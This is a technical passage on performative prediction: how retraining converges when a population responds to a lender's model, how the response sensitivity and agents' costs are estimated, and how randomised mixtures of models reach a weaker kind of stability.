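As with damping, the benefit depends on the direction of the response. The forecaster at the start, whose outcome is always 1 minus the forecast, alternates between 0.2 and 0.8 when using only the latest outcome. Averaging the last two outcomes gives

0.2, 0.8, 0.5, 0.35, 0.575, 0.5375, 0.444,

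which converges to 0.5. The same method works for the outcome 1 − kθ whenever k is below 2.

If the response reinforces the model, averaging slows convergence. For the outcome 1 + 0.5θ, the distance to the stable model is multiplied by about 0.64 each round instead of 0.5. For 1 + 2θ, when θ can be any real number, averaging doesn't help, because if all the earlier models are at least d above the stable one, so is their average, and the next model is at least 2d above it.

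Negative weights can help even then. If the response is 1 + 2θ, deploying 0 gives an outcome of 1 and deploying 1 gives an outcome of 3. With weights of 2 and −1, the combined data have mean 2 · 1 − 3 = −1, which is the stable model. The lender can find these weights by requiring the weighted average of the deployed models to equal the weighted average of their refits. This method extends a straight line through two observations, so it is exact only for a linear response, and it magnifies sampling error.

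With many parameters, even the best weights can't speed up convergence by much in the worst case. Khorsandi and colleagues construct a problem that meets the W1 condition and in which each new dataset brings only one more coordinate of the stable model into play. They conclude that the distance to the stable model can't shrink faster than (ρ/2)^t. Their formula for the stable model actually gives the stronger limit

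(ρ/(2 − ρ))^t

when ρ is below 1. At ρ = 0.9, cutting the distance by a factor of 1,000 would still take about 34 rounds, compared with 66 for ordinary retraining.

Their experiments are more encouraging. In the simulation with rejected applicants, with δ = 0.55 and averages over 500 runs, using two datasets instead of one nearly halved the change in a model's loss when the population responded to it. Larger windows added less. But this change is also small when a method updates its models slowly, and after 50 rounds all the methods had nearly the same performative risk. Older data also helped in a second simulation, where two ride-hailing firms set prices at 11 locations in Boston, although it made results worse in the first rounds. In that simulation a higher price lowers a firm's own demand, and averaging suits this kind of opposing response.

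### Measuring ε from deployments

All these guarantees depend on constants that a lender doesn't know. Two deployments do give a lower bound, since

ε ≥ W1(D(θ), D(θ′))/‖θ − θ′‖.

Suppose two models are 0.5 apart, and applicants report on average 0.1 fewer open credit lines under one than under the other. The value of a single feature is a 1-Lipschitz test function, so W1 is at least 0.1 and ε is at least 0.2. Choosing the test function in advance also avoids the upward bias that comes from computing W1 directly from samples. Two finite samples from the same continuous distribution are always some distance apart in W1, so a lender who used that method would find a response even if there were none.

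No finite number of deployments gives an upper bound on ε without further assumptions, because the map may be steeper between the models the lender tried. In the earlier example with a steep stretch between 4 and 4.4, deploying 0 and 10 gives outcomes of 1 and 4.2, so the ratio is 0.32, although ε is 3.

Retraining also provides a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of G with no extra work. If one step has length 0.6 and the next has length 0.8, the constant is at least 0.8/0.6, or about 1.33. This constant is more useful than ε because it isn't affected by changes in the data that leave the fitted model the same.

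Even the lower bounds require the population to have finished responding. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that this may take hours for drivers who follow a navigation system and years in other settings. A lender who measures too early will usually underestimate ε, and one who deploys the second model during a recession may mistake its effects for borrowers' response to the model.

Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no work that has recorded a distribution map from real deployments. Such a record would cover only the models tried, would be tied to one architecture, and could be expensive or unethical to collect. The phone experiment in Kenya came fairly close because it measured behaviour under several payment rules, but predicting behaviour under other rules still required a model of people's costs.

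### Inferring agents' costs

*Microfoundation Inference for Strategic Prediction* (Bracale, Somerstep and colleagues, 2024) estimates such costs from data collected before and after a deployment. It assumes that agents best-respond and that the learner knows the benefit b(w; θ) of presenting features w. Even under these assumptions, the data can't identify an arbitrary cost function, because each agent reveals its marginal cost only at the features it chose, one point for each deployed model.

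They therefore restrict the cost to a *Bregman divergence*,

c(w; x) = φ(w) − φ(x) − ∇φ(x)·(w − x),

where φ is a strictly convex function. This leaves one unknown function of a single point instead of a function of two. Setting marginal cost equal to marginal benefit gives

∇φ(w) − ∇b(w; θ) = ∇φ(x).

The learner doesn't need to know which agent moved where. If φ is right, the left-hand side, computed from the features after deployment, has the same distribution as the right-hand side, computed from the features before deployment. The method chooses the φ that minimizes the Wasserstein-2 distance, which averages squared distances, between the two distributions. One deployment is enough to identify the cost if the benefit is strictly concave and has a finite maximum.

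An estimate of φ gives an upper bound on ε. If φ has curvature of at least m everywhere and the benefit is concave, the earlier argument for strongly convex costs gives ε = L/m. In the credit-line example, suppose there is only one feature, the benefit is the score itself and the cost is quadratic. A change of 0.5 in the weight moved applicants by 0.1, so the cost has curvature 5 and ε is exactly 0.2.

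This upper bound depends on the assumed shape of the cost. Suppose the true cost of a shift s is s⁴/4, so that agents facing a weight θ shift by θ^(1/3). A learner who deploys θ = 1 sees a shift of 1 and, assuming a quadratic cost, infers that ε = 1, but the map isn't Lipschitz near zero. The Bregman class doesn't contain this cost either, because the only Bregman divergences that depend on the shift alone are quadratic.

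With several features, the learner also has to deploy models that reward enough different combinations of them. If every deployed model rewards the same combination, the learner can't tell from the data how easily agents could change another, and ε depends on the combination that is easiest to change.

Bracale and colleagues prove that the squared error of their estimate falls at least as fast as n^(−2/d) for n observations of d variables. With ten variables, halving the bound on the unsquared error takes about 1,000 times as much data.

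They test the method on real credit data with simulated responses. With 200 observations before deployment and 200 after, they recover the cost well if they use the correct benefit function. With the wrong benefit function, the estimated cost is biased, but the predicted responses remain accurate except for models much larger than the one deployed. This helps in estimating ε, which depends on the response, not the cost. But the simulated agents always maximise benefit minus cost, so the tests don't show whether real applicants do.

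Misjudging how agents respond can greatly increase a model's prediction error. In an example by Bracale and colleagues, a learner fits a linear regression, and agents raise their scores without changing their outcomes. With one standard normal feature and a true coefficient of 1, a learner who assumes a cost curvature of 1 chooses a coefficient of about 0.59. If the true curvature is 0.1, this model's expected squared error exceeds the noise variance by about 12.3, compared with 1 for a model that predicts zero for everyone.

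### What later methods assume about ε

Zhong, Liu and Liu (2025), in *Nonlinear Performative Prediction*, try to make sensitivity measurable by defining it through prediction errors. Their classifier minimises ½‖θ‖² plus the average error multiplied by a weight w, which the user chooses. Their ε bounds how much a certain average error changes between the data of two deployed models, relative to the distance between the models. Retraining converges if εw is below 1.

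A lender can compute this change for two models after deploying both, but the theorem requires the bound to hold for every pair. This ε depends on w, because its definition involves the refitted models. Reducing w also changes which model is stable, as the penalties discussed earlier do.

Other recent methods take the sensitivity as given. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) assumes the original W1 condition in parameter distance. *Performative Risk Control* (2025) adjusts decision thresholds step by step to control a chosen risk, and requires the user to set a safety parameter larger than the map's sensitivity. The simulations in *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* test confidence intervals for the stable model, but they fix ε in advance. If agents' responses are noisy, a lender who knew how badly agents misjudge the rule could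 put an upper bound on the sensitivity, but that knowledge would also have to come from a model of behaviour.

An underestimate can spoil an otherwise sound method. Mahrous and Di Pietro divide n observations among rounds of retraining, discard the first B models and average the next B, where

B = log n/log(1/ρ), rounded up.

With n = 100,000, B is 17 if ρ is 0.5 and 110 if ρ is 0.9. If the lender assumes ρ is 0.5 but it is actually 0.9, up to 17% of the initial distance to the stable model can remain when the averaging begins.

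## Stability without any continuity assumption

A lender that can't bound ε, or whose distribution map jumps, can still reach a weaker kind of stability by choosing at random among several models. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* proves that this kind of stability is achievable for every distribution map. The lender picks successive models with a standard online learning algorithm, keeps them all, and then draws one uniformly at random whenever it needs a model. After enough rounds, no single fixed model does noticeably better than the random choice on the data that the random choice produces.

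### Stable mixtures

A *mixture* μ is a probability distribution over models. The lender draws θ from μ, deploys it and observes data from D(θ). Define the gap of a mixture as

Gap(μ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)] − min E[ℓ(Z; φ)], with θ drawn from μ and Z from D(θ),

where the minimum runs over all fixed models φ in Θ. The mixture is stable if its gap is zero or negative. (It can be negative because each model in the mixture faces only its own data, while φ has to face all of it.) A mixture that always draws the same model is stable exactly when that model is performatively stable.

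Take the earlier example without a stable model, where the outcome is 1 if θ is below ½ and 0 otherwise, and the loss is (Y − θ)². Let the lender draw ½ − η or ½ + η with equal probability, for some small positive η. The lower model produces the outcome 1 and the upper one produces 0, so each misses by ½ + η. The best fixed forecast for an even mix of 0s and 1s is ½, with a loss of ¼. The gap is therefore

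(½ + η)² − ¼ = η + η²,

which is 0.0101 for η = 0.01 and can be as small as the lender likes. Plain retraining alternates between 0 and 1. An equal mixture of those two models has a loss of 1 and a gap of ¾, so it is far from stable.

No mixture is exactly stable, because some fixed forecast always has a lower loss. Let p be the probability of drawing a model below ½, which is also the share of outcomes equal to 1. The best fixed forecast is p, and its loss is p(1 − p), which is at most ¼. Every model's forecast is at least ½ away from the outcome it produces, so the mixture's loss is at least ¼. A stable mixture would therefore need both losses to equal ¼. The mixture's loss is ¼ only if it always draws ½, but then every outcome is 0 and the fixed forecast 0 has zero loss.

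### Regret and the theorem

In online learning, a learner picks a model θ_t in each round, and an opponent who has seen θ_t then picks the loss function for that round. If the opponent always uses ℓ(z_t; ·) for some data point z_t, the learner's *regret* after T rounds is

Regret_T = Σ ℓ(z_t; θ_t) − min Σ ℓ(z_t; φ),

the extra loss compared with the best fixed model in hindsight. A *no-regret* algorithm keeps this below a bound that grows more slowly than T, whatever the opponent does, so the average regret per round goes to zero.

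A population that reacts to the deployed model is one such opponent, and usually a mild one. Suppose the lender runs a deterministic no-regret algorithm on single observations z_t drawn from D(θ_t), and the loss is bounded. The theorem states that the uniform mixture over θ₁, …, θ_T has an expected gap of at most

Regret_T/T.

One no-regret algorithm for strongly convex losses is to refit on all past data instead of only the latest. In the flipping example, a lender who starts at 0 then deploys

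0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7,

and so on, tending to ½. With squared loss and a single number, this is damped retraining with λ = 1/t in round t, so the corrections keep shrinking. The uniform mixture over these models has a gap of 0.19 after 10 rounds, 0.025 after 100 and 0.003 after 1,000. Refitting on the latest data alone alternates for ever, and the gap stays at ¾.

### From sampled losses to expected losses

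To prove the theorem, fix a model φ to compare with. Let a_t = ℓ(z_t; θ_t) − ℓ(z_t; φ) be the difference in loss on the observation from round t, and let A_t be the expected value of this difference over D(θ_t). The definition of regret gives

a₁ + … + a_T ≤ Regret_T.

The mixture's expected loss exceeds that of φ by (A₁ + … + A_T)/T, so the proof must relate the a_t to the A_t.

Because the algorithm is deterministic, the earlier observations determine θ_t, and z_t is a fresh draw from D(θ_t). So A_t − a_t has mean zero given the history before round t. The running total of these differences is a *martingale*, a process whose expected next change is zero whatever its history. The total therefore also has mean zero, and on average over the samples the mixture's loss exceeds that of φ by at most Regret_T/T.

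The contraction theorem requires a Lipschitz map because its proof compares models fitted on two different distributions. The proof here only compares two models on the same observation, so the distance between D(θ_t) and D(θ_{t+1}) doesn't matter.

Averaging over samples weakens the result slightly, because φ has to be fixed before the lender sees any data, and the best φ for the mixture the lender ends up with may depend on the sample. A second version of the theorem covers sample-dependent φ with high probability if the loss is also Lipschitz in the parameters, but it adds an error of order √(d log T/T), where d is the number of parameters. Whether the faster rates below hold with high probability is an open question.

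The proof also doesn't assume that the data depend only on the current model. If applicants remember earlier rules, the same argument shows that no fixed model would have had a much lower average loss on the data that the whole sequence of models produced. This result covers only the data already produced, because drawing from the same models again might produce different data.

The theorem also extends to several lenders who each run a no-regret algorithm, however strongly they affect one another. Their joint mixture consists of the combinations of models they deployed in the same round, so they would have to coordinate their random draws to reproduce it.

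### How fast the gap shrinks

The rates come from standard regret bounds. Let G be the largest length of the loss gradient and R the diameter of Θ.

| Loss | Algorithm | Bound on the expected gap |
|---|---|---|
| Convex | Gradient steps of size R/(G√t) | 1.5GR/√T |
| γ-strongly convex | Refitting on all past data, or gradient steps of size 1/(γt) | G²(1 + log T)/(2γT) |
| Squared or log loss, linear model | Online Newton step | 2(1/a + GR)·d·log T/T |

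In the flipping example, G = γ = 2, so the bound after 100 rounds is 0.056, about twice the actual gap.

Squared loss for a linear model, (y − θ·x)², isn't strongly convex for a single applicant, because changing θ without changing θ·x leaves the loss the same. The loss does curve in the direction of its gradient, which is enough for the online Newton step, a method that uses past gradients to estimate curvature. The constant a is the smallest ratio of the curvature in that direction to the squared length of the gradient. For squared loss with errors of at most 1, a is ½. For log loss it is e^(−M), where M is the largest absolute score θ·x. If M is 10, 1/a is about 22,000, and the bound is of little use until T is very large.

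These guarantees need only one observation per round, whereas the earlier guarantee for retraining on finite samples required a number of samples that grows exponentially with the dimension of the data.

### Why mixtures are easier to find

In the flipping example, a single model produces only 0s or only 1s, and neither matches a forecast near ½. A mixture of models can produce any share of 1s in between, which covers the values that the map jumps over. An approximately stable mixture therefore exists even though no single model is stable.

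Randomising also makes the search easier. Anagnostides and colleagues proved PPAD-hardness and their lower bound on refits for finding a single stable model, but a stable mixture doesn't have to contain a stable model. For a fixed φ, the excess loss of a mixture is linear in its probabilities, so the search no longer involves a fixed point.

With a convex loss, θ is stable if F(θ)·(φ − θ) ≥ 0 for every φ in Θ, where F(θ) is the average gradient at θ on the data that θ causes. *Expected Variational Inequalities* (Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2025) studies inequalities of this form in general, and replaces the single θ with a distribution over θ that satisfies the inequality on average. Approximate solutions then exist even if F is discontinuous, and an algorithm can find them in time polynomial in d and the number of digits of accuracy.

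The same contrast appears in game theory, where finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard but finding a *coarse correlated equilibrium* is easy. Such an equilibrium is a joint distribution over the players' actions in which no player would gain by committing to one fixed action in advance.

The alternative φ must be fixed. If the lender could instead replace each drawn θ with any φ(θ), it could replace every model with that model's refit, and the mixture would be stable only if every model in it were stable. Zhang and colleagues show that the problem then becomes PPAD-hard again, although it stays tractable if φ(θ) must be linear in θ.

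### Reaching a stable mixture with few deployments

The no-regret method deploys a new model for every observation. In September 2026, Farina and Perdomo showed how to find a stable mixture with far fewer deployments. They started from a proof that uses the minimax theorem to show that such a mixture exists.

Suppose the lender chooses a mixture μ, a critic chooses a model φ, and the lender pays the critic the mixture's loss minus φ's loss, both measured on the mixture's data. If the critic chooses first, the lender can deploy φ and pay nothing. The payment is linear in μ and, when the loss is convex, concave in φ. Sion's minimax theorem then implies that the lender can do almost as well by choosing first, so for every α > 0 there is a mixture with a gap below α.

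The algorithm searches for the φ that the critic would choose. After deploying θ, the lender estimates the average gradient g of the loss at θ on the resulting data. By convexity, φ can beat θ on those data only if g·(φ − θ) is negative. The lender keeps only the models that satisfy this condition, deploys one near the middle of the remaining region, and repeats. Once the region is small enough, no φ beats every deployed model by more than a small margin. The lender can then compute weights for the deployed models so that no φ beats the weighted mixture by more than about α. This last step requires no further deployments.

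With one parameter, this amounts to bisection. In the flipping example, deploying ½ produces 0, so only lower forecasts could do better. Deploying ¼ produces 1, so the lender moves up to 3/8, then 7/16, and so on. After ten deployments, an equal mixture of ½ and the latest model, ½ − 1/1024, has a gap of about 0.0005. Refitting on all past data still left a gap of 0.003 after 1,000 deployments.

In general, the number of deployments is of order d·log(1/α), up to logarithmic factors in d and in the problem's other constants. Ignoring constants and these factors, that is about 70 deployments for d = 10 and α = 0.001, compared with about a million at the no-regret rate for convex losses. The method needs about 1/α² observations per deployment, or about 1/α if the loss is strongly convex. Farina and Perdomo also prove that, when α is below a constant divided by d, no algorithm can improve on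 the deployment count by more than a logarithmic factor in d.

The distribution map need not satisfy any condition, but Θ must be convex and bounded with a non-empty interior, and the loss must be convex with bounded gradients. Convexity of the loss is necessary. For example, if the outcome z always equals the deployed forecast θ, which lies between 0 and 1, and the loss is 1 − (z − θ)², then every model has the highest possible loss on its own data. Every mixture of models has a gap of at least ¼, because always forecasting 0 or always forecasting 1 would lower the average loss on the same data by at least that much.

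### Turning the mixture back into one model

A lender who wants a single model can average the parameters in the mixture. Farina and Perdomo prove that if the loss is strongly convex, its gradient is Lipschitz in the data, and D is Lipschitz with ρ ≤ 1, the averaged model is stable to within α. They present this as a reason to use mixtures in general, since doing so loses nothing where the earlier theory applied. The result covers ρ = 1, where plain retraining can cycle, and the number of deployments doesn't grow as ρ approaches 1.

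However, a small gap doesn't necessarily mean the average is near the stable model. If the outcome is z = 1 + 0.99θ and the loss is ½(z − θ)², the stable model is θ = 100, but a model 0.14 away from it has a gap of only 0.000001.

The averaging step requires the Lipschitz condition again. In the flipping example, the average of ½ − η and ½ + η is ½, which always produces the outcome 0 and has a gap of ¼. The theorem also requires the mixture to satisfy the averaged gradient inequality of Zhang and colleagues, which is stricter than stability. The deployment-efficient algorithm guarantees this inequality with enough observations per deployment.

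Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, obtains a single stable model under strong feedback by penalising large predictions, provided the response is affine in the deployed prediction. As in the earlier example with the outcome 1 + 2θ, the penalty changes which model is stable. But Hardt shows that the lender can work out the strength of the feedback from two consecutive refits and use it to calculate the stable model of the original, unpenalised problem.

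The method fails for the flipping response, which isn't affine. With the loss ½(z − θ)² + θ², retraining from 0 gives 1/3 and stays there, although the outcome is 1 throughout. The same calculation would then give 1 as the stable model, but deploying 1 makes the outcome 0, so 1 isn't stable.

### What a stable mixture doesn't guarantee

Stability on pooled data is a weak requirement even when ρ is below 1. Farina and Perdomo give an example with outcome 2θ/3 and loss ½(z − θ)², where plain retraining converges to 0. A mixture that draws θ = 0 with probability ¼ and θ = 1 with probability ¾ is also exactly stable. Its outcomes are 0 and 2/3, and its average loss is 1/24, the same as that of the best fixed forecast, ½, on the pooled data. A lender who kept separate records for each model would see that the model θ = 1 always overpredicts by 1/3, and refitting on its data alone would give 2/3.

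So a lender who goes back to ordinary retraining may leave the mixture at once. In the flipping example, refitting either model in the mixture once on its own data produces a different model. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* argues that the lender has no incentive to retrain, because no single model would do better on the mixture's data. This argument is convincing only if the lender pools the data and looks for one replacement.

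The models don't have to converge either. Suppose a lender forecasts a pair of numbers, restricted to length at most 1, and the outcome is always the forecast rotated by 45 degrees and doubled in length. If the lender starts away from zero and refits on all past data with squared loss, the forecast grows to length 1 and then keeps rotating. It completes a rotation each time the number of rounds grows about 535-fold, even though the gap of the mixture goes to zero.

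A stable mixture can also have a high performative risk. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved an earlier result of this kind for predictions that influence a binary outcome but not the features. In his example, an event has probability p + 0.01 if the forecast p is at most ½, and p − 0.01 if it is higher. No forecast is exactly right, but an equal mixture of ½ and a number slightly above it is almost stable. Its squared error is about ¼, nearly the worst possible, while always forecasting 0 or always forecasting 1 has an error of 0.01.

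In the flipping example, by contrast, any mixture with a gap of at most α has a loss within α of the optimal loss, which is ¼. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* leaves open which conditions on the distribution map make stable solutions optimal in general.

The theory also assumes that people respond to the model the lender has drawn, not to the mixture. The paper defends this with the Wisconsin dropout system, where a school would act on the prediction a student received. The assumption is less plausible for applicants who prepare before the draw. Suppose a lender will use a cutoff of 50 or 60 with equal probability, and an applicant has a true score of 57 and a reach of 5. If she knew the cutoff was 60, she would move up to it, because this costs 0.6 and acceptance is worth 1. Before the draw, moving would raise her chance of acceptance only from ½ to 1, a gain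 worth less than 0.6, so she stays at 57. The resulting data are not an average of D(50) and D(60), and the guarantee no longer applies. The lender could avoid this by announcing each drawn model and waiting for applicants to respond, for example by drawing a new one every quarter.

People may also object to being treated differently by chance. Two applicants with the same features could get different decisions because the lender drew different models for them. Using nearly identical models doesn't necessarily help, because people's outcomes can still differ completely. In the flipping example, forecasts of 0.499 and 0.501 lead to opposite outcomes. Farina and Perdomo argue that randomising is unavoidable in general, since a single stable model may not exist or may be too hard to find. That explains why a lender might need a mixture, but it doesn't resolve the applicants' objection.
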